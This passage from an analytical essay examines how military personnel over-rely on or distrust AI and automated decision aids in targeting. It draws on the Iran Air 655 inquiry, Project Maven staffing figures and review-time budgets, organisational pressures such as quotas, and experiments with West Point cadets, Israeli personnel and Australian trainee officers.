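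The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), however, found that AEGIS correctly recorded the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and transponder code but did not identify it as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that the system "was never advertised as being capable" of telling one type of aircraft from another, so the crew had to make that judgement. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, the label used under standing guidance in the Gulf for every track that originated in Iran.

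The belief that the airliner was an F-14 fighter came from an instrument. About three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor saw a military transponder code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. It appeared on a readout separate from the main AEGIS track data, which held only the airliner's actual code, of a kind that civilian aircraft use. Investigators found that the supervisor had left his readout trained on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

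The second error concerned altitude. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. The consoles showed that it was climbing, and it was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. But Rogers was directing a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the large screen in front of him could not display live altitude. His air-warfare adviser could have seen the climb on his own console but passed on the spoken reports without checking it.

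Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, consulted Navy medical specialists in stress. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who already expects an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the crew member or his listeners confused the figures for range and altitude. Under either explanation, nobody read the correct altitude, weighed it and decided that the machine was wrong.

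The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion, although it does show the harm in leaving good machine data unused. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the AEGIS data alone. But the crew overlooked one instrument reading and firmly trusted another, the stray military code. Crowe doubted that correcting either error would have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship from a partly military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. But General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the reports of a descent might have been pivotal.

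The nearby frigate Sides tracked the same aircraft, and her captain judged it no threat. His ship was not directly in the aircraft's path, which made it easier for him to judge calmly. The military was investigating itself and cleared everyone involved, so its account of the crew's motives deserves some caution. The altitude figures, however, come from the ship's data tapes.

The remedies suggest that officials at the time attributed the failure to what the crew could see and how they coped with stress. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators. None of these measures would make a sceptical officer trust a computer.

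### What under-reliance costs

Suppose an analyst working alone correctly sorts 80 of 100 vehicles into launchers and lorries, and the software correctly sorts 92. They disagree about 20 vehicles, and the software is right about 16 of those. If she always backs her own judgement, she makes 20 errors where the software would have made 8. She will also have been right about four vehicles that the software got wrong, and these may be the ones she remembers. She would do best to overrule the software on those four alone, which would leave only the four errors they share, but she would need some way to tell those four from the other 16.

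The harm from rejecting a correct recommendation depends on what the software recommended. An officer who dismisses a correct missile warning leaves people exposed to the attack, and one who wrongly rejects an enemy launcher as a target lets it survive. If the software correctly marks a building as a school and an officer overrules it, civilians may die. Shereshevsky accepts that military AI might help forces distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, a benefit they lose if they ignore it. On the other hand, an officer who resists proposals to strike but accepts warnings about civilians will sometimes save lives by rejecting a correct proposal.

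People learn to ignore warnings when many are false alarms. If only one alert in ten is real, an officer who dismisses them all will be right nine times out of ten. That would still be a bad policy if the real alert warns of an incoming missile and each false one sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

Distrust also slows analysts down. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with only twenty people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. Much of that saving would disappear if the twenty felt they had to redo the software's work by hand. Some of the extra time would be well spent on the cross-checking that American doctrine requires. But repeating checks that the software does more reliably wastes time and leaves less of it for checks that only a person can do.

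### How one person can make both errors

Evidence that people distrust the machine when deciding on strikes does not rule out deference elsewhere, even by the same person. An analyst might spend the morning accepting hundreds of boxes that the machine has drawn on satellite images, then spend the afternoon arguing against a proposed strike on a block of flats. She accepts the boxes to save effort, since they are usually right and few seem important individually. She has more reason to study the strike because it is a single decision with her name on the result. Her scepticism may also come too late if the case for the strike rests on boxes she accepted that morning.

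This would explain part of the conflict between the two bodies of research. Skitka's students had to handle 100 events while steering toward a target, whereas a participant reviewing a single strike can give it her full attention. But stakes and workload do not explain all of it. Holbrook's participants mostly deferred to the robot even in simulated decisions to kill, although nobody would hold them responsible for a real death.

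The balance may shift from distrust towards over-reliance as AI produces more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. The figures are illustrative, and his own concern is that armed forces will attack far more of what the law permits, but such volume could also reduce aversion to the machine. An officer who reviews two targets a week can treat each as a grave decision. If she reviews 50 in an eight-hour shift, she has less than ten minutes for each, and approving a strike may start to resemble the routine work in which people defer to machines.

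## The view that organisations, more than individuals, cause over-reliance

When an officer has to review 50 proposed strikes in a shift, her superiors have set that number. They also decide how many colleagues share the work, what evidence appears on her screen and what procedure she must follow to reject a target. Those who blame organisations argue that these choices determine how much checking is possible, whatever the reviewer's psychology.

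Sometimes orders cause the error. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might instruct staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. They attribute the resulting harm to decisions high in the command rather than to automation bias in the operator. Suppose a headquarters orders analysts to report a vehicle as a launcher whenever the software scores it above 80, although half the vehicles with such scores are lorries. An analyst who obeys will report as many lorries as launchers, however alert she is. Raising the threshold might reduce these errors, but training her about automation bias would not.

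A command can have the same effect without such an order by leaving analysts too little time to check the software's output. An analyst who has two minutes for a ten-minute check will rely on the software even if she distrusts it.

### A budget for review

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 targets a day and keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, with no breaks and no other tasks. Together the reviewers have 14,400 minutes a day, an average of 14.4 minutes per target. If a proper check takes an hour, they can properly check only 240 targets a day. Checking all 1,000 would take 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or 126 people working eight-hour shifts without a day off.

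CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces struck more than a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran, so a thousand a day is a realistic number. According to an article in War on the Rocks, that tempo leaves about 86 seconds per decision. This assumes that one person handles every target in turn. Ten people working in parallel would have 14.4 minutes per decision.

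Neither figure shows how long anyone spent on a real target. Armed forces prepare many targets before a war, and ten reviewers given 1,000 targets over 100 days could have spent one working day on each. But an early review protects people only if nothing at the site has changed since. Reviewers still have to check targets that appear during the fighting within the time available each day.

The hour is an assumption too. In *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps says that its software let it review and approve a sensitive target within two hours. That is elapsed time and may include several people's work, so it doesn't directly show how long each reviewer spent. It does suggest that an hour is not too high an estimate for a difficult case.

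A commander whose reviewers cannot keep up can add staff, strike fewer targets, accept shorter checks or concentrate on the doubtful cases. If the ten reviewers spend an hour on each of the 100 most doubtful targets, they have a little over nine minutes for each of the other 900. This works well if someone can tell which targets are doubtful. Choosing them by the software's own confidence score will give the shortest checks to the errors with the highest scores.

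### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The claim that 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. The larger cell handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. The corps developed Maven through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

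Probasco leaves out operational details because the system is in use. She reports that the corps' commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the project's progress by how efficient its targeting was. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the software speeds up the work, but it does not show how many wrong targets either group would have accepted. Practice targets on an army range are also easier to judge than a house in a city where a family may be living.

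The 2,000 people may not all have belonged to the cell. Smith, in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, writes that the team handling targets that emerged during the 2003 campaign had 25 members. In three weeks it developed more than 3,000 targets and assigned more than 2,000 for attack. Probasco says that the cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, and *Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay on the bureaucracy of targeting, counts about 2,000 people in the targeting process for the entire theatre. The figures are compatible if a small cell drew on a large organisation, but then the comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is between one cell and another cell plus everyone who supported it.

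Much of that support consisted of checking targets. Before the invasion, Air Force targeting specialists and other experts reviewed every selected target and refined every aim point at two conferences. They also listed more than 1,000 facilities that aircraft were not to strike. During the campaign, the team that handled urgent targets estimated the risk to civilians before each strike and looked for a weapon that would reduce it, according to *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003).

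Staff also moved data by hand between systems, which software can do faster and probably with fewer errors. The headcounts do not separate this clerical work from checking, so Maven may have saved mostly clerical labour, or it may have removed some checks. The 20 people may also have relied on target files and no-strike lists that others still had to maintain.

A large staff did not guarantee accuracy either. *Kill Chain* recounts that Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting in 2003, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. It attributes the failures to the speed of the process. But the intelligence was wrong, and a slower process would have helped only if staff had used the extra time to find better evidence.

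Army leaders now hope that units with Maven can make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. *Kill Chain* calculates that 20 people would each have to make one every 72 seconds. These decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. An analyst can dismiss an obvious lorry in a few seconds, but she can't establish who lives in a house in 72 seconds unless someone has already done that research.

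### When the command counts output

An organisation that measures success by a machine's output can over-rely on the machine even if no individual is careless. In the late 1960s the US Air Force scattered about 20,000 acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle supply route into South Vietnam. Computers in Thailand used the sensors' signals to predict where convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The sensors could not distinguish a truck from an ox cart, and the North Vietnamese triggered false detections with recordings of engines.

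*Kill Chain* recounts that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. When reconnaissance flights could not find the wrecks, airmen invented a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" to explain their absence. The Air Force already had evidence against the sensor system, and better-trained sensor operators would not have changed how it measured success.

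Quotas can also weaken review. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, General Wesley Clark demanded 2,000 targets. *Kill Chain* summarises the work of Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who served there as a US Navy intelligence officer. According to Lindsay, the demand made it easy to justify almost any target as connected to the Serbian government. But in Smith's account, the list grew from 250 targets to 976, less than half of what Clark wanted, and NATO approval was slow because staff struggled to show that strikes were militarily necessary. The quota encouraged weak nominations, but a separate body could still delay them.

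American and British officers led different shifts at the air operations centre that ran the 2003 campaign in Iraq. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe later studied how they handled urgent targets. *Kill Chain* reports his finding that British-led shifts were slower but had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant harm to civilians or their property. The British officers worked under stricter rules and reconsidered the risks before approving a strike.

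Since both nations' officers worked in the same centre, the difference is hard to attribute to technology. But nobody assigned targets to the shifts at random, and serious incidents are rare enough that a few shifts could avoid them by luck. Fyfe also partly credited the British officers' "more reserved, conservative personalities", so even this case does not separate the effect of the organisation's rules from that of the people who applied them.

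### Loss of skill and groupthink

An imagery analyst learns what a launcher looks like under snow by searching thousands of images, most of which show nothing of interest. If software takes over that search, the next generation of analysts will have had less practice when they have to overrule the software. The loss of skill may go unnoticed for years, because the experienced analysts who remain can still catch the software's mistakes.

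Smith describes how the US Air Force ran short of such skill within eight years. After the 1991 Gulf War, it abolished its career field for targeting officers and cut their training. By the Kosovo campaign, a shortage of trained analysts was hampering imagery analysis, target development and damage assessment. AI had no part in those cuts, but a service that expects software to replace analysts could make similar ones before it knows whether the software can do their work.

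Skilled analysts also need to feel able to object. Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts in order to preserve agreement. Lindsay found something like it when he studied how special operations forces in Iraq chose their targets. Staff took part in the unit's work by producing targets. As the folder on a suspect grew thicker, they found it harder to question the assumptions behind it and became less inclined to ask whether he was an enemy at all.

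Formal procedures can lead an organisation to disregard a doubt even when someone raises it. On the night in 1999 when NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an intelligence analyst called headquarters to say he was uneasy about the target. Staff there asked him specifically about collateral damage. He could not name a concern of that kind, and the strike went ahead.

An AI score could make such objections even harder, because an analyst who doubts a target that the software ranks highly has to disagree with the software, the colleagues who accepted its ranking and perhaps the commander who introduced the software. This is a plausible extension of Lindsay's work, but the folders and slides he studied did not involve AI.

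### Pressure to adopt AI

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 adds to the pressure on units to adopt these tools. Baptist News Global's *AI goes to war and schoolchildren are dead* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls the US military "an AI-first warfighting force". The Pentagon has also made the Maven Smart System a programme of record, which gives it an established place in military budgets. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) refers to CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and forces of all its services.

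An officer whose superiors want to see AI in use may find it awkward to report that her unit rejects a third of the AI's recommendations or needs twice the planned staff to check them, even though using a tool doesn't require accepting everything it produces. CSET warns that organisations may make hasty or under-resourced decisions because they misunderstand what AI can do. It sees a particular danger in extreme situations, when commanders will accept more risk and the software seems easy to use.

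In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that the Pentagon encouraged AI while dismantling safeguards. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI, and then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that the department under Hegseth scrapped these policies and eliminated the jobs. Her article is a polemic and does not estimate how many mistakes those employees would have prevented. But the original plan shows that a military can adopt AI and pay for checking at the same time.

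Crootof also disputes the idea that such checking reduces military success. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so the correlation does not prove that caution made the missions succeed.

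### Too many lawful targets

Shereshevsky and his co-author Yuval Shany argue that AI weakens military restraint by making lawful targets abundant, a danger that even perfect checking would not remove. The laws of war do not require an armed force to strike every lawful target. In practice, forces hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and attack everything the law allows.

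Shereshevsky's illustrative rate of 50 targets a day would produce 18,250 in a year, compared with 100 from a human-led process. Suppose every target is genuine and each strike is expected to kill one civilian, which the commander lawfully judges not excessive in relation to the military gain. Striking them all would kill 18,250 civilians instead of 100, even though no reviewer had wrongly deferred to a machine. The command would have made the decision to strike every available target.

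War on the Rocks describes a related distinction in British targeting practice, where a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In the article's example, an enemy commander is a lawful target but is also in secret talks about a ceasefire. Identifying him more accurately does not settle whether to kill him, and someone needs time to think about that decision.

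Shereshevsky presents the argument about restraint as theoretical and says that nobody yet knows whether armed forces would destroy much less without AI. In a bitter urban war, they might attack as widely as their staff could manage even without it. He and Shany explore a proposal that, when civilians are at risk, would permit AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that "high-value" would be hard to define and that the rule might encourage the other side to hide its forces among civilians.

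### How faster analysis could help

Supporters of AI reply that it can give people more time for judgement. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, said that analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves 96 minutes for everything else. If software halved the mundane work, an analyst would have 288 minutes for judgement, and could give each of four targets 72 minutes instead of 24. But if her superiors responded by assigning her 12 targets, she would again have only 24 minutes for each, and if they assigned more than 12, she would have less time for each than before the software was introduced.

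The 18th Airborne Corps used its time well. Its soldiers relied on the software but still watched for its faults. Probasco reports that they noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The corps had planned for such corrections by pairing 90-day development cycles with regular exercises.

War on the Rocks suggests using AI in the review itself, for example to find relevant precedents or to argue against a proposed strike. It also concedes that questioning the AI's output can use up the time the AI saves, and that software may determine which options a commander sees. Faster analysis therefore improves judgement only if the command limits the number of decisions or provides enough people to make them.

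Organisations cannot be the whole explanation, because people in laboratories follow bad advice even when they have no quota or commander. But most experiments fix the workload and instructions, so they cannot show how much over-reliance comes from how a headquarters sets these. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

### Where the three views part

The most direct disagreement is over how trained personnel respond to bad advice from software. If people defer too readily, soldiers and analysts should follow much of that advice even when they have the time and evidence to check it. If distrust is the larger problem, they should more often reject good advice. On the organisational view, their behaviour should change markedly with their orders and workload.

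It also matters whether later reviewers catch what an analyst misses, which depends on whether they look at separate evidence or read the same file.

Real operations are harder to interpret than experiments because a mistaken strike does not by itself show that a reviewer deferred to the software. Investigators also need to know what the software recommended, what else the reviewer could see and how long she had to decide.

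The remaining dispute is over remedies. If training reduces errors while workload and procedures stay the same, analysts' individual habits were an important cause. If errors fall only when the command adds reviewers or slows the pace of work, the organisation was the greater cause. Any test of this has to count the times analysts reject good advice from the AI as well as the times they accept bad advice.

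## What experiments on military and intelligence personnel show

Four recent projects have tested how people respond to AI advice on a military task, three of them with military personnel. Their main results conflict. Cadets at West Point seldom followed wrong advice. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from software. Labels imitating AI output had no measurable effect on Australian trainee officers. The results conflict partly because of what the researchers counted. A changed answer or an approved strike shows that someone followed the software, but not whether the software was right.

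### What the curve of AI knowledge measures

The West Point study reused a task that Horowitz and Kahn had designed for their 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to classify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers made this advice right or wrong at random. They also described some teammates as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing.

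Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn examined how the rate for AI advice varied with participants' background in AI, measured by an index of what they knew about AI, what they had heard about it and what they had used. The estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, and then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias and the fall as better judgement of when to rely on AI.

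The rate of changed answers cannot establish this because, like the rate of agreement with software, it combines good and bad reliance. Suppose a participant's first answers are right in 50 of 100 rounds. The advice is right half the time, so it contradicts 25 of her correct answers and 25 of her mistakes. She finishes with 75 right answers if she changes only those 25 mistakes, but with 25 if she changes only the 25 correct answers. In both cases she has changed 25 answers, which puts her at the peak of the curve.

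Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Many of them could barely do the task, so it was reasonable to take advice from a teammate who claimed extensive testing.

A figure in the paper's appendix is more informative, because it separates changes that corrected a mistake from changes that introduced one. Among people who had scored poorly in practice, corrections made up about half of these changes for those with the least background in AI and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. In that group, people who knew more about AI used its advice better. The estimate for the most knowledgeable is less certain because it describes very few participants. The background index averaged only 0.23 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

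Survey participants showed little sign of a general preference for machines. They changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the teammate had been extensively tested, but more often for the algorithm when the teammate was still in testing. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

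### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course at West Point invited 529 cadets to take the same test, and 236 completed it. They earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing, whatever their score. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main results use only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

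Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever makes cadets less prone to automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice. The finding about good advice probably does not hold up, but the finding about wrong advice does, although people followed wrong advice more often than the percentages suggest.

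Kahn and colleagues write that these percentages cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals appear to include trials in which it agreed. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice. Random advice on a choice between two answers contradicts the first answer half the time, which leaves about 262. Kahn and colleagues report 516. For the public, the expected numbers are 1,560 and 780, and the reported total is 1,592.

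The researchers coded anyone who received correct advice and did not change her answer as having rejected it. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, heard the AI agree and confirmed her answer would count as averse to algorithms. If the AI was right in half the trials, then under this coding cadets rejected 89 per cent of the correct advice they received (229 cases), and the public rejected 90 per cent. People who distrusted the AI that much would hardly ever have changed an answer. It is far more likely that most of them had already reached the right answer themselves.

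Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that someone may keep her first answer because she is confident in it and not because she distrusts the system. But the problem with the totals is more serious because it undermines their conclusion that people rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. To measure aversion, they would need the number of trials in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right, which the appendix does not give.

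The count of people who followed wrong advice is sound, because nobody can switch to an answer she has already given. Only the denominator needs attention:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if that was half of them | 7.8% | 18.0% |
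| Share of trials in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, if people did as well as in practice | 10% | 35% |

The fourth row agrees with a separate statistical model in the paper, which uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The model's rates, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, are better to quote than 3.9 and 9.0. The last row is only an estimate, but it covers only cases in which people abandoned a correct answer.

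The cadets did better on all of these measures, but it is harder to say why. They were much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and someone who can recognise a tail shape needs less help. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Many in the public group could not interpret the evidence they were given, so some of their "automation bias" was help-seeking. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar, and they came from one selective American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries.

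Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) draws a conclusion the experiment cannot support. The researchers did not train the cadets or test them before and after a course. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI probably contributed to the results, but say they cannot prove it. Comparing new and final-year cadets would begin to test the effect of that teaching, and randomly assigning cadets to a course would test it better.

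Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, 8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6 per cent, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. (The paper's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high as its text does, so the ratio is more reliable than the levels.) The advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the cadets gave extra weight to a claim that had no bearing on accuracy. Kahn and colleagues treat the result as a sign of calibrated trust, and an officer should generally give more weight to a tested system, but a contractor or headquarters that exaggerated a system's testing might mislead the cadets in the same way.

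### Israeli personnel and the approval of strikes

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, has the largest of the military samples. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The paper is the full account of the work that Shereshevsky uses to question the fear of automation bias. In the design that the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes, participants assess intelligence that either AI or human analysts provide about a target.

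Participants most strongly preferred intelligence from human officers when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, this is "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", and features explaining the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine.

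This was aversion, in the sense of rejecting good advice, only if the advice was good. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions deliberately wrong recommendations or gives a rate at which participants approved mistaken strikes. Without such cases, the experiments measure how willing people are to approve a strike rather than whether they over-rely on AI.

Officers can trust software less than they trust human analysts and still over-rely on it. Suppose they approve 90 of 100 strikes that analysts propose and 80 of 100 that software proposes, and that 30 proposals in each group rest on a mistaken identification. Even if all 20 of their rejections of the software's proposals were correct, they approved ten mistaken strikes on its advice. They over-relied on the software if they had evidence that would have exposed those mistakes and did not look at it. If all 100 of the software's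 proposals were sound, however, the same 20 rejections would be errors of excessive caution.

The finding of "no automation bias" means that participants deferred to the machine no more than to a human source. The result is still useful because many people who warn about AI in targeting assume the opposite, and it comes from a large sample of military personnel using a realistic copy of an AI targeting system.

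Fuller information increased approvals, so the reluctant participants may have objected more to the missing evidence than to the machine. An officer may assume that a colleague has looked at the intercepts behind a recommendation and could answer questions about them. The officer can't assume this about a bare recommendation from software, so it is sensible to ask for more before approving a strike that will kill bystanders. The extra approvals were not necessarily good decisions, since detailed information can also make a mistaken target look convincing.

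### Australian trainee officers and labelled video

Some of the advice in the Australian experiments was definitely wrong. In August and September 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Almost half of the trainees had taken a course in military ethics. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission with a remote weapon controlled by a mouse. The gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

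In one scene, a stranger in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past a colleague holding a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and others had none. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it complied with the rules of engagement and the laws of war.

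The labels had no statistically significant effect in either scene, but what the stranger was carrying did matter. The published estimates imply that participants in the first scene shot most of the people holding cameras. By these estimates, participants watching the sharper footage decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera. With blurrier footage, the figures were about 82 and 14 per cent.

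An accurate label might have prevented many of those mistakes, yet correct labels did not detectably improve decisions. This is better evidence of under-reliance than the West Point figures, because there was a known right answer and participants often got it wrong without using the help on the screen. However, the researchers estimated the effect of labels across all the clips in a scene, not separately for those with cameras, where participants most needed help. In the second scene, participants were right about 95 per cent of the time, so correct labels could not improve their decisions much.

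The study is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the first scene in sharper footage, the estimated effect of correct labels on the odds of a correct decision was zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a half. The estimates for the second scene are even less precise.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants may have discounted the labels because the briefing warned that they could be wrong. The warning cannot be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students received a similar one and still followed most of their aid's wrong instructions. However, those students had several tasks at once, while the Australian gunners only had to watch one person. Dobos and colleagues also point out that people tend to trust what they see for themselves over information from an unfamiliar tool. The Australians, unlike Holbrook's participants,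 could see the object the whole time.

The kind of advice also differs. A label that reads "rifle" leaves the decision to the gunner, and Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias with systems that recommend an action. The Australian result therefore does not show that officers would be equally unmoved by a ranked list of targets.

### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Surveys of soldiers' attitudes are easier to run than experiments with planted errors, but they are a poor substitute. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* presents experimental evidence on how US military personnel feel about working with machines. It also cites a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed that finding. Neither study shows how the same soldiers would respond to a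 wrong identification on a screen.

The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about the benefits of AI but also more worried about its dangers. Cadets who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while in the public group those who agreed led by about 27 points. The cadets' scepticism may not have protected them from bad advice. In the statistical model of Kahn and colleagues, neither a person's trust in AI nor their background in it significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice.

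That last result is in some tension with the curve from the earlier survey, but does not directly contradict it. The West Point model tested for a steady rise or fall, so it would probably miss a curve that rises and then falls, and it drew on only 870 trials. Anyone who wants to use the curve to decide how much AI education officers need should first check that it also appears when the outcome measured is following wrong advice, not just changing an answer.

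### How far the results apply to analysts

None of the four projects had participants do an intelligence analyst's job. Identifying an aircraft took seconds, and the Israeli participants judged intelligence that someone else had assembled. An analyst has more time and more sources, so she has a better chance of catching the software's mistakes. She also has more opportunities to skip a check than a participant with one picture and one question, who has hardly any.

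The national-security professionals in Logg's experiments discounted advice from both algorithms and people. They are in some ways closer to analysts than cadets are, but their task was numerical forecasting. Kahn and colleagues also cite work by Mary Frame and others on decision-support software for planning the routes of intelligence-gathering missions. Route planning is part of collection, and people who do it well with software may still be poor at judging the information collected.

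Experience could help or hurt analysts when they use AI. In the aircraft survey, people who were good at the task were harder to influence, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them less likely to benefit from good advice. An analyst might reject a wrong label on a vehicle she has studied for years but accept a wrong translation from a language she cannot read, because she lacks the skill to check it.

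### What the experiments say about the three views

The four designs differ most in whether the researchers planted errors and in what they measured:

| Participants | Advice wrong by design? | Could participants check it? | What the main result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 adults in nine countries | Yes, about half | In the easier rounds | How often people change an answer |
| 236 West Point cadets | Yes, about half | Yes, in the trials used for the main results | How often people follow wrong advice |
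| 2,015 Israeli personnel | None reported | They had more information in some versions | Willingness to approve a strike |
| 81 Australian trainee officers | Yes, some labels | Yes, by watching the video | Whether labels affect the decision to fire |

The results from the cadets and the Australians are the hardest to reconcile with the view that people defer too readily. Given a simple task, their full attention and the evidence in front of them, future officers mostly stuck to what they could see. Cadets followed perhaps one piece of wrong advice in twelve, or one in ten counting only advice that contradicted a correct answer. They did not accept advice automatically, but the rate is not negligible. At one in twelve, a headquarters that received 60 wrong identifications a day would pass on about five of them, assuming its staff could see the evidence as well as the cadets could.

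The evidence for excessive distrust of AI is weaker than the headlines suggest. The "aversion" at West Point is largely an artefact of how the researchers appear to have counted. The Israeli participants preferred human sources, but the results do not show that this led to worse decisions. The best evidence comes from the Australian trainees, who ignored accurate labels and shot people holding cameras, but the study was small and the trainees had heard that the labels might be wrong.

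The experiments show very little about organisations, because none of them varied orders, staffing or quotas. The closest they came was varying the difficulty of the aircraft task. In the 2022 survey, the rate of changed answers rose by about 3.5 percentage points with each step up in difficulty, which meant less time or more of the aircraft hidden. People who cannot see an aircraft's tail have good reason to rely on advice, so even this small effect may not be bias. A better test would give two groups the same images and software, but allow one group two minutes for each decision and the other ten.

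### Rare errors, silent software and real consequences

Researchers plant many errors because studying rare ones requires many more judgements. The cadets received roughly 258 pieces of wrong advice in the easier rounds. Had the AI been wrong only 2 per cent of the time, they would have needed to make about 12,900 judgements, or 55 each, to encounter as many. A typical cadet would still have met only about one error. To test whether trust builds up over a long run of correct advice and then fails, each cadet would have to judge hundreds of images.

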